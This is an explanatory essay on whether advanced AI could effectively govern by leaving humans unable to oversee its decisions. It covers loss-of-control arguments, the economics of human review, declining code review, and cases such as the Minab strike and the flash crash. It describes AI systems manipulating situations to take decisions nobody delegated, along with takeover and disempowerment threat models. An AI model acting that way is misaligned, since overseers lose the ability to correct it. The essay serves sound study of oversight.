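# Whether advanced AI would leave humans so powerless that AI effectively governs

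## What does it mean to say that AI would govern?

To say that artificial intelligence (AI) would govern means that AI systems would determine the course of human affairs, whether or not any law gave them the right to. This could happen without a coup or a machine in public office. Parliaments and company boards could go on meeting while the outcomes depended on systems that nobody in the room could direct any longer. Two arguments lead to this prospect, and both start from AI that surpasses human intellect. In one, people stop using human deliberation for most decisions because it becomes too slow and costly. In the other, AI outclasses people so badly that it makes the decisions regardless of the rules. Writers usually discuss both under existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

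### Early versions of the idea

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a society has destroyed every machine invented in the previous three centuries. Turing did not explain how control would pass from people to machines. Later writers tried to, including Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who worried about machines that act too fast for their operators to step in.

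Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist whose bombs killed three people over seventeen years, described a slower route in his manifesto. He expected people to let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions brought better results. Without giving power away or losing it to a deliberate seizure, people would "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that refusal stopped being practical. Eventually the decisions that kept society running would be too complex for humans to make intelligently, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted the passage in a book, and Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, reprinted it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (*Wired*, 2000). Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning of the passage.

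The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an economic version in *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014). He argued that human desires are almost the only force that pushes the future steadily in any particular direction, and he saw organisations as a weak early rival. A firm such as PepsiCo can pursue a corporate mission, but it remains subject to human interests because it consists of people with a legal duty to other people. Christiano expected human interests to have less influence over organisations once machines do nearly all productive work, including management and investment. Seven billion people would then be trying to oversee the equivalent of seven trillion knowledge workers, or a thousand per person, and later perhaps ten times as many. He called this the most speculative of the three impacts he predicted and the one that political or technical coordination was most likely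 to prevent.

### The arguments, step by step

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, writing in 2024 for AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-run effects of AI, broke the reasoning into premises. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* has five steps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk):

1. AI systems will become much more competent than humans at making decisions.
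2. Most decisions will therefore probably go to AI systems, wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems will also often be able to make decisions that nobody meant to give them, because their skill will let them manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, humans will lose control of the future.
5. If humans do not control the future, the future will be bad according to human values.

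The superiority in step 1 may be in quality of thought, cheapness or speed, so the premise is easier to satisfy than it looks. A system that reasoned no better than a competent clerk, at a thousandth of the price, would qualify. Any of the three advantages gives people a reason to hand decisions over, as in step 2. Step 3 depends mostly on quality of thought, since a cheap and mediocre system has no obvious means of outmanoeuvring anybody. The complaint that human deliberation costs too much therefore belongs with step 2, and the claim that the better mind decides regardless of the rules belongs with step 3. AI Impacts illustrates that claim with the coronation of Henry VI of England, a child king who held official power but was far less competent than the adults around him. The group's shorter summary, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, omits step 3, so its version of the argument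 depends only on people handing decisions over.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* has four steps:

1. Advancing AI may bring very rapid change in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change reduces people's ability to exert meaningful control, because people need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. The pace of events could become so fast that human involvement is negligible.
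4. If humans have no continuing part in choosing the future, the future is likely to be bad by human lights.

Control here includes the ordinary tasks of staying safe: noticing a problem, responding before it grows, correcting course, and preparing for trouble in advance. The accompanying analogy is a car's stopping distance, which includes the distance the car travels before the driver reacts, and even perfect brakes can't shorten that part.

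The speed argument is mainly about the pace of events, such as new weapons arriving faster than anyone can adapt to them. An AI system may also reach in a second a decision that takes a manager a week, but AI Impacts classes that advantage under the inferiority argument. The speed argument does not by itself imply that AI would govern, because events could outrun people and AI systems alike, leaving nobody in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. The speed argument leads to government by AI only if AI is still choosing the direction of events.

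### Three readings of "most decisions"

The inferiority argument rests mainly on step 4. The main objection is also to this step, since people already rely on software that far outperforms them and do not seem to have lost power to it. Whether the step holds depends on what "control" and "most" mean.

Control over a decision is the ability to set its goals, check how the agent carried it out, change it and reverse it. Chin and colleagues define control a little differently, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the result is not a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it would happen anyway. Their definition puts more weight on success and less on the power to reverse a decision. Under both definitions, a person can have control without performing any of the steps between setting a goal and achieving it. When a thermostat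 holds an office near 20°C all day, the people who chose that temperature control it.

"Most decisions" can mean at least three things. AI could make more than half of all decisions. It could make the decisions that account for most of what is at stake. Or it could set the goals that all other decisions serve.

It would be odd to say that AI governs a household just because it makes most of the decisions there. Suppose a couple's heating software decides once a minute whether to run the boiler, or 1,440 times a day, while the couple make sixty decisions between them, from what to cook to whether to change jobs. The software's share by count is 96%. If the household spends $50,000 a year, including $2,000 on heating, the software's share by stakes is 4%, using money as a crude measure of stakes. The software has no share in the choice of ends, because the couple picked the temperature and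 the budget.

Now the couple hand their savings of $450,000 to an investment program and instruct it to prepare for retirement at 65 without taking large risks. Software now makes the decisions about $452,000 of the $500,000 at stake that year, or about 90%. The couple still chose what the money is for, and they can read the statements, change the instruction or move the money elsewhere, so they have kept control under every part of the definition. They would lose it if the program could redirect the savings to some purpose of its own and they could not stop it.

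Less obviously, the couple could lose control if the program kept to its instruction but they could never withdraw the money or give a new instruction. If they decided at fifty that they would rather start a business, the program's hold on 90% of what they own would determine how they lived, even though it had not chosen any end for itself. Making a large share of decisions by count therefore amounts to very little. An AI governs if it either chooses the ends or holds most of the stakes in a way that people cannot undo.

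Ends and means are harder to separate in practice than in this example. The phrase "without large risks" leaves the program to decide how much income the couple should give up for safety, which is partly a decision about the kind of old age they want. Chin and colleagues describe goals as a hierarchy, in which lower-level goals serve higher-level ones. For example, a delivery company sets the routes and schedule, and the driver sets goals for driving them. People can lose control of lower-level goals and still control the higher ones. But a vague high-level goal leaves many decisions to whoever sets the goals below it, and a state's goals, such as security or prosperity, are vaguer than a delivery company's. AI could therefore come to choose ends gradually, without anyone noticing when it began.

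The choice of reading also affects descriptions of the present. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, judged that individual humans still guided the majority of economic activity, and that people had delegated only a small number of choices to algorithms for product recommendation, trading and logistics. This judgment is plausible for its date if choices are weighed by their stakes, but doubtful if they are simply counted, because a recommendation or trading system makes so many separate choices in an hour.

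### Giving, taking and taking back

Economists call the party that decides or advises the agent, and the party it acts for the principal. A principal delegates when it lets an agent decide but keeps the right to withdraw that permission, as the couple did with their investments. An AI system takes a decision from its principal when it settles the matter without permission. It might move the couple's savings unasked, or describe the options so selectively that they always pick the one it favours. In the second case, the couple keep formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but lose real authority, effective control over what happens.

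Showing that people would hand decisions to AI takes different evidence from showing that AI would take them. For the first, it is enough to show that people find the AI's decisions better, cheaper or quicker. The second requires showing that a system can manipulate people or circumstances and has a goal that the manipulation would serve. The drift Kaczynski describes requires only that people hand decisions over. Each act of delegation is sensible, but together they lead to a result that nobody chose.

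Whether the handover can be reversed is a separate question. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent when no realistic way of restoring human influence remains. An off switch is not enough, since the people in Kaczynski's passage still have one but depend too heavily on the machines to use it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes how a reversible handover could become irreversible. Each round of decisions that bypasses people weakens their institutions' capacity for judgement, until people can still vote but lack the expertise and social standing to contest what the AI decides.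 This is a conjecture about a world that does not yet exist, but it suggests checking whether people keep the skills they would need to take decisions back.

In this debate, disempowerment means that people lose the ability to influence outcomes that matter to them, which can happen even if they live comfortably. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich while their share of economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models, treats deference to AI as harmless in itself but disempowering when it leads to, for example, a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not the person's own.

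Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. In domination, AI holds illegitimate power over people. (A basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its benefit has power over the players but does not dominate them.) In incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build decent lives. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Government by AI is closest to disenfranchisement. Humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense if a single dictator steered the world by whim, because a human would still be steering. Similarly, in the second scenario in Kaczynski's passage, a tiny elite keeps control of the large machines and everyone else loses it, so people would still govern, using AI. *Thoughts on AI pause* mentions a borderline case, a future "dominated by AI"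 only in the sense that humans have stayed in power and upgraded their own brains until their intelligence counts as mostly artificial.

Both AI Impacts arguments end with the premise that a future outside human control would be bad. This premise does not follow from the earlier steps, so people can accept those steps and still reject it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, that aligned AI (AI whose goals fit what people want) could do better on every count, and that refusing to hand over control to it might be a grave mistake. AI Impacts itself lists the objection that deliberate steering may have little to do with whether civilisations survive. On the other side, Christiano said he would be sad to see descendants maximising some uninteresting value that people had given them only because it was easy to specify. Defending the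 premise would require an account of what makes a future good and some evidence about the goals AI systems would actually pursue, but neither is needed to work out whether AI would govern.

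## When does human judgement cost more than it is worth?

Handing a decision to AI makes economic sense when a person's judgement would cost more than it adds. Suppose an AI system has decided something, such as whether to grant a refund, and a person could check the decision before it takes effect. The check pays for itself when

*q × r × L > c + d*

On the left side, *q* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *r* is the chance that the reviewer catches and fixes the error, and *L* is the loss if the error stands. Together, they give the average loss that a check prevents. On the right side, *c* is the cost of the reviewer's time and *d* is the loss from the delay.

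Factories have long used a simpler version of this rule, which assumes a perfect inspector and no delay. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* describes this version, the all-or-none rule of W. Edwards Deming, an expert on quality control. A factory should inspect every part if inspecting one costs less than the average repair bill it avoids, which is the share of defective parts multiplied by the cost of repairing a product that contains one. Otherwise it should inspect none.

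If a reviewer earns $60 an hour and spends six minutes on each decision, each review costs $6. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer fixes half of its errors, a review saves 0.5% of the amount at stake on average, so it is worth doing only when more than $1,200 is at stake. If the AI improves until it is wrong 0.1% of the time, the threshold rises to $12,000, even though the reviewer still fixes half of the errors.

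A more reliable AI also makes reviewers harder to motivate. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose the company pays the reviewer a bonus for each right decision. With the 1% error rate, careful checking raises the share of right decisions only from 99% to 99.5%, so if checking takes $6 worth of effort, the bonus must reach $1,200 to make it worthwhile for the reviewer. The company would pay that bonus on nearly every decision, including all those the AI got right unaided. An hourly wage is cheaper, but it gives the reviewer no reason to check carefully.

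The delay caused by human review can matter more than the reviewer's wages. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team whose members check AI drafts while other work waits. A reviewer should check a draft only if its chance of containing an error exceeds a threshold, which rises with congestion and falls when missed errors do more harm or the reviewer is more skilled. When risky drafts became more common in the model, the queue grew and the threshold rose from about 11% to 33%, so the team let more doubtful drafts through unchecked. In the refund example, if a queue brings the full cost of a review to $24, the threshold rises from $1,200 to $4,800. Some decisions must be made too quickly for any human to review them.

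AI can also make checking cheaper. One objection AI Impacts lists to its speed argument is that AI will probably speed up the detection of risks as well as their arrival. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand code changes or guide their review. If such help cut the cost of a review from $6 to $1.50, the threshold would fall from $1,200 to $300. But Catalini, Hui and Wu warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI it checks. If relying on such a checker meant the reviewer caught only 10% of errors, the threshold would be $1,500, higher than for the original $6 review.

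### When no stakes are high enough

As *r* falls, the threshold rises without limit. A reviewer who fixes one error in a hundred is worth $6 only when at least $60,000 is at stake, and one who never fixes any is never worth it. The argument from inferiority concerns this last case. If the AI understands the matter so much better than the reviewer that the reviewer can't tell its mistakes from its insights, checking is pointless even if it costs nothing.

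Review can stop helping well before that, because reviewers also overturn decisions that were right. Call the chance of this *f*, and assume that wrongly overturning a good decision costs as much as letting a bad one stand. The average benefit of a review is then

*[q × r − (1 − q) × f] × L*

If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer fixes half of its errors, overturning 0.2% of the AI's correct decisions (*f* = 0.2%) raises the threshold for worthwhile review from $1,200 to nearly $2,000. With an *f* of 1%, review does more harm than good, and the loss grows with the stakes, averaging $4,900 on a $1 million decision. If the AI is wrong only 0.1% of the time, the same reviewer does harm by overturning more than about one correct decision in 2,000.

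Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) state the condition more simply in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*: review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the AI on the cases under review. A person who is less accurate overall can therefore still help with cases the AI often gets wrong. They tested the idea on a model that predicts when the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. They set illustrative costs of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert review. Having an expert check every day would cost 1 a day even if the expert never made a mistake, while a fully automatic policy tuned to these costs cost about 0.60 a day. Sending the expert only the 31% of days on which the model was least confident lowered the cost to about 0.42 a day.

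The salmon example also shows a limit to the accuracy condition. A missed warm day costs 33 times as much as a false alarm, so an expert less accurate than the model could still be worth having if most of the expert's mistakes were false alarms. The same is true of a bank clerk who can hold a suspicious transfer until the customer confirms it. Holding a good transfer for an hour does little harm, while letting a fraudulent one through may empty the account. People could therefore keep the right to pause a model's decisions long after it stopped making sense to replace those decisions with their own.

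The rule also takes *L* as given, but someone has to decide what counts as a loss. A person whose review doesn't help catch errors may still be the right person to set the goal.

### Many decisions, little at stake

The threshold lets AI make nearly all the decisions while controlling very little of the total value at stake. For example, a company's AI might make 10,000 decisions a month, of which 100 have $1 million at stake each and the other 9,900 have $100 each, for a total of almost $101 million. If people review only the 100 large decisions, they review 1% of the decisions but about 99% of the value.

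If 1% of decisions are wrong and a reviewer fixes half the errors, reviewing a large decision prevents an average loss of $5,000, far more than six minutes of the reviewer's time costs. Reviewing the small decisions would cost $59,400 and save $4,950. The company has good reason to leave those to the AI, and its managers still control almost everything that matters to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement, in which people approve only those individual decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people, and otherwise watch for exceptions or review overall results.

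But small decisions add up. If the company grows until its AI makes ten million small decisions a month, these involve $1 billion in total, ten times as much as the large ones. At a 1% error rate, the AI's mistakes cost $10 million, but no single decision is worth a $6 review. The company can instead review a sample of 1,000 decisions for $6,000, and if many errors have the same cause, finding it could save millions. Sampling works less well when the harm comes from many decisions combined. For example, a thousand loan refusals may each be defensible but together cut a neighbourhood off from credit.

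Someone also has to decide which decisions are large. Suppose the company leaves this to its AI, which classifies five of the 100 decisions worth $1 million each as small. Those five are worth $5 million, about five times as much as the original 9,900 small decisions together. Some software developers already use AI for this kind of sorting. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, a quarter of the developers used AI to decide which code changes deserved their attention.

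DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested how well language models decide whether to act on their own predictions or pass a case to a person. They gave eight models tasks such as approving loans and predicting hotel cancellations. If a wrong action costs four times as much as the person's time, a model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. By default, some models usually acted when they were little more than 50% accurate, while others passed most cases to a person even at 90%. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious. The models overrated their own accuracy in 66% of the comparisons.

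Training may fix the problem. After researchers trained one of the models to calculate the expected cost of acting, it sorted decisions almost perfectly, even on a kind of task it had not trained on. But it had to be told how accurate its predictions were. Otherwise it produced an unsupported figure and sorted only about 84% of decisions correctly. Real decisions seldom come with a known accuracy or cost. An AI that sorts them also partly chooses what people see.

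### Is human review disappearing from software?

Software offers the best evidence so far, because AI now writes much of it and companies keep records of who checks it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output per engineer within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main code.

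The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. Average output rose from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Developers' own use of AI accounts for roughly a 1.5-fold increase. The rest of the rise happened across all developers at once in early 2026, and the data aren't enough to tell how much of it was due to AI. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how heavily, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The extra pull requests were larger than the old ones, which makes it unlikely that developers met the target by splitting up their work.

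The company now had about three times as many pull requests but only one and a half times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled. It kept up by letting more changes bypass its reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Careful review did not get faster, and the slowest tenth of pull requests that received it took about 73 hours or more in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

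This seemed to do little harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the AI made few errors that would force a company to undo a change, or perhaps the missing reviews had rarely caught them. Either explanation would make those reviews poor value by the rule. But these measures miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain, and He and colleagues don't rule out either problem.

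There are signs of the same trend elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable use of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with detectable use, although that gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor. Among developers who run fleets of AI agents, the rate fell below 30%. It was only about 50% for the same group in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so part of the difference from other developers is due to who these developers are rather than to the agents.

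Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that human work still limited how much finished software was released. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Three generations of tools together raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%. The pattern fits a model in which AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, so more AI output adds little without more human effort.

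The contrast between 180% and 30% is slightly misleading. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate the effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, because these can't release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than 30%. Part of the human bottleneck is deliberate, because people built the agents so that somebody else has to make the release. Reviewers are also not the only limit. App stores gained many new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, perhaps because the apps were poor or customers had not yet found them.

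The GitHub study therefore suggests that people still limited how much software got finished, while the company study shows what an employer may do when it meets such a limit. People who are a bottleneck have some power over the result, but everyone waiting for them has a reason to bypass them. At this company, people stopped checking many individual changes but still chose what the software was for, and an executive's decision had started the whole process.

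### When competition removes the reviewer

A company that drops human review can undercut one that keeps it, but only if the extra errors cost less than the review did. Suppose two rivals each make a million AI decisions a year, with $500 at stake in each. At the same error rate and $6 per review as before, review costs $6 million a year and prevents losses of $2.5 million. The company that drops it gains $3.5 million a year, and its rival will probably have to follow. If $2,000 is at stake in each decision, review prevents losses of $10 million, so the company that drops it is $4 million a year worse off and competition favours the one that keeps it.

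This protection works only if the company bears the loss. If an error costs $2,000 but $1,500 of that falls on customers or strangers, the company counts only $500 and drops the review, although society would be better off with it. Catalini and colleagues make this the central danger in their economic model. They expect automation to keep getting cheaper while the cost of checking its work stays tied to human time. Each company then has a rational reason to use unchecked AI, even as hidden losses build up for everyone. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure those losses. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a similar failure in which companies automate too much because each ignores the customers' income that its automation destroys.

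A company that drops human review saves money at once, but its worst errors may take years to appear. By then it may have driven its careful rivals out of business. A company worth $10 million also can't lose more than $10 million, so it has little reason to guard against an accident that would cost others $1 billion.

A calculation for a single decision misses some of the value of review. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing and checking routine cases. Catalini and colleagues argue that automating those cases leaves fewer people able to check AI later, a problem they call the missing junior loop. Dropping review today lowers the rule's *r* in the future, which makes dropping more review look sensible. No single company has much reason to prevent this, because the experts it trains can leave for a rival. With fewer people able to check AI, delegation would be harder to reverse.

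*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* goes further and argues that institutions which see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck will rationally remove it. By the rule, this is rational only for decisions below the threshold. Above it, an institution that removes its reviewers loses money if it bears its own losses. The paper also proposes that people should have to deliberate over high-impact decisions, even when AI would decide better, to keep them in practice. That would be wasteful if review only caught errors, but it could be worthwhile if it preserves the option of taking decisions back from AI.

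### Liability, insurance and regulation

Laws can change the result by changing who pays. If the company in the earlier example had to compensate everyone its errors harmed, it would again face the full $2,000 loss, and review would be worth its cost. This works only if victims can trace the harm to the decision and the company can afford to compensate them. Catalini and colleagues call for liability rules that make companies bear the rare, very large losses too. They also expect the ability to insure the results of AI work to become a competitive advantage.

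Insurance could either encourage or discourage human review of an AI's work. If an insurer charges the same premium with or without review, a company has less reason to pay for it. A discount would give the company more reason, but insurers would offer one only while review reduced claims. Once reviewers overturned more good decisions than bad ones, an insurer with good data would charge more if the company let them overrule the AI.

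Regulation can require human judgement even when it costs more than it is worth. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a main safeguard against the risks of AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the Act as requiring that the people in charge be able to interpret a system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stay aware that they may trust it too much. The EU's data protection law also gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. Where such rules apply, a company can't gain an advantage by openly dropping its reviewers, because its rivals have to keep theirs too.

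A company required to have people review its AI's decisions can still gain an edge by making review as cheap as possible. On a $100 decision, a $6 review prevents 50 cents of losses on average, so the company will pay for it only if the expected fine for skipping it is more than $5.50. A three-second click by the same reviewer costs five cents and might satisfy an inspector who checks only that somebody approved the decision. A regulator who wanted real review would have to measure whether reviewers catch errors, for instance by planting known mistakes among the decisions they see.

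## Which decisions come too fast for people?

Human review can be worthwhile and still come too late. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people could lose effective control of their machines simply because they act too slowly. A driver may see a wall ahead and still hit it before he can stop the car. Even a machine no cleverer than its operator could finish a task before anyone understands how it is doing it, and criticism would then come too late to matter.

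Wiener thought an off switch would not be enough, because people who could stop a machine at any moment may not know until too late that they should. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who cannot stand because he can't sense the position of his body. Whether a decision comes too fast depends on how quickly people learn what the machine is doing. In another of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner, who learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

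### Too many decisions or too little time

Throughput is how many decisions people can handle in a period, and latency is how long a single decision may take. Hiring more reviewers raises throughput. If decisions arrive at a rate of *λ* per hour and each review takes *t* hours, the number of reviewers who must be at work at any moment is

*n = λ × t*

A company with 10,000 refunds to review each day, at six minutes each, needs about 42 people at work around the clock, or 125 on eight-hour shifts. That may be expensive, but it is possible. Each review must also fit within the time allowed, *T*:

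*t ≤ T*

Some decisions come too fast for people, however many reviewers there are. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to react to a light, so even a million reviewers would be no use if a decision must take less than a hundredth of a second. A team can sometimes save time by dividing up a decision, but somebody still has to put the findings together.

Reports of fast-moving events often give only a rate, which makes it hard to tell which condition has failed. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, with help from the Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software and turns intelligence into recommended targets. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but 100 reviewers working in parallel around the clock would have almost two and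 a half hours for each target. By the end of the first month the total was 13,000, or about 430 a day, which would give the same 100 reviewers more than five hours per target.

These figures are only arithmetic and do not describe how the military reviewed its targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, said that operators had very little time to check the intelligence. The arithmetic does suggest that a shortage of time for fixed targets comes mostly from choices about staffing and scheduling. Planners can study a building for weeks before a war begins, but they may have only minutes to decide about a missile launcher that is about to drive away.

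### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, including 123 children. An Iranian prosecutor put the total at 156.

There is strong evidence that the missiles were American. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, described an early Pentagon finding of a US "targeting error", and a UN fact-finding mission later attributed the strike to the United States. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit, but the US government had not directly accepted blame by July. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon still had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November.

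Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises their account. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. For years, satellite images had shown dividing walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts noticed these changes, but the information never reached the main database used for targeting.

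EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that Maven included the school among its recommended targets and that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

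It is still unclear how much the AI contributed. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered the strike, and David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a person had made the final decision. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials' account is right, the database had been wrong for years and a look at recent images could have revealed the mistake. The Minab strike is therefore weak evidence that the decision came too fast for people, and better evidence that the military sped up producing targets without speeding up its checks to match.

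### How trading became too fast for traders

Some decisions in financial markets must be made faster than any person can make them. The best-known failure is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which the two main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed in a joint report.

At 2:32 p.m. an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts that tracked the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within milliseconds, bought many of the contracts and then began trading them rapidly with each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders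 exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell more than 5% in under five minutes.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price soon started to recover.

The market for individual shares had no such coordinated pause. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved sharply, so that staff could assess the risk. Each firm's pause was prudent, but together they left few buyers. Some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60% from those shortly before. The selling program may not have been the only cause. US prosecutors also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had placed large orders that he intended to cancel.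 He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016.

Two years later Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, had much more time to react and still lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC, a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on an old trading function, and on the eighth server the signal still did so. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, that function sent out orders without keeping track of how many shares it had already bought or sold. Knight's system made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while handling just 212 customer orders.

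Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. They could have switched everything off, but they did not know what was wrong. The failure was an example of Wiener's ataxia in a system that people had built themselves and that had little or no intelligence.

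### Limits and pauses set in advance

People who can't make each decision can still decide beforehand what a machine may do and when it must stop. Five weeks after the flash crash, the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. A more refined rule, also a trial at first, began to replace it in 2013 and became permanent in 2019. It blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

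A separate rule, known as a circuit breaker, covers the whole US stock market. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. Falls of 7% halted trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread.

A circuit breaker needs a measurable sign of trouble, but it works without anyone diagnosing the cause or noticing a warning email. Other limits apply to single firms. Since 2011, US brokers have had to run automatic checks that block orders above preset limits. Knight's checks were inadequate, and the SEC fined the firm $12 million for breaking that rule.

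With such limits, people keep most of their control and lose only the chance to approve each trade before it happens. They still choose the purpose of the trading, examine the results and change the rules. They can also reverse some trades, as the exchanges did after the flash crash.

Trading limits can themselves fail. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. Investors appear to have rushed to sell before the market shut, and the regulator suspended the rule after four trading days. Choosing a good threshold takes experience, and regulators can gain it because most market failures cost money that somebody can afford to lose.

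In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then fill them together at a single price. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, so a trader who reacts a millionth of a second before the others can take the whole profit. One kind of profitable price gap typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit from each gap stayed about the same. Traders had spent heavily on speed just to keep up with one another. Batch auctions would remove most of the reward for being faster than a rival, though they would not give people time to think.

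Few markets have done this. The Taiwan Stock Exchange, which used to hold an auction every five seconds, switched to continuous trading in 2020. An exchange can slow down everyone who trades on it, but it has to compete with other exchanges for their business.

### Will competition push people out of war?

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks war could become too fast for people to make each decision, as trading has. He told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that a small part of war already runs at machine speed. Since at least the 1980s, some warships have had defences that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically once the crew switches them on. Scharre expects the automated part of war to grow over several decades, until swarms of drones respond to each other along an entire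 front. People would then be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but not to intervene in each exchange.

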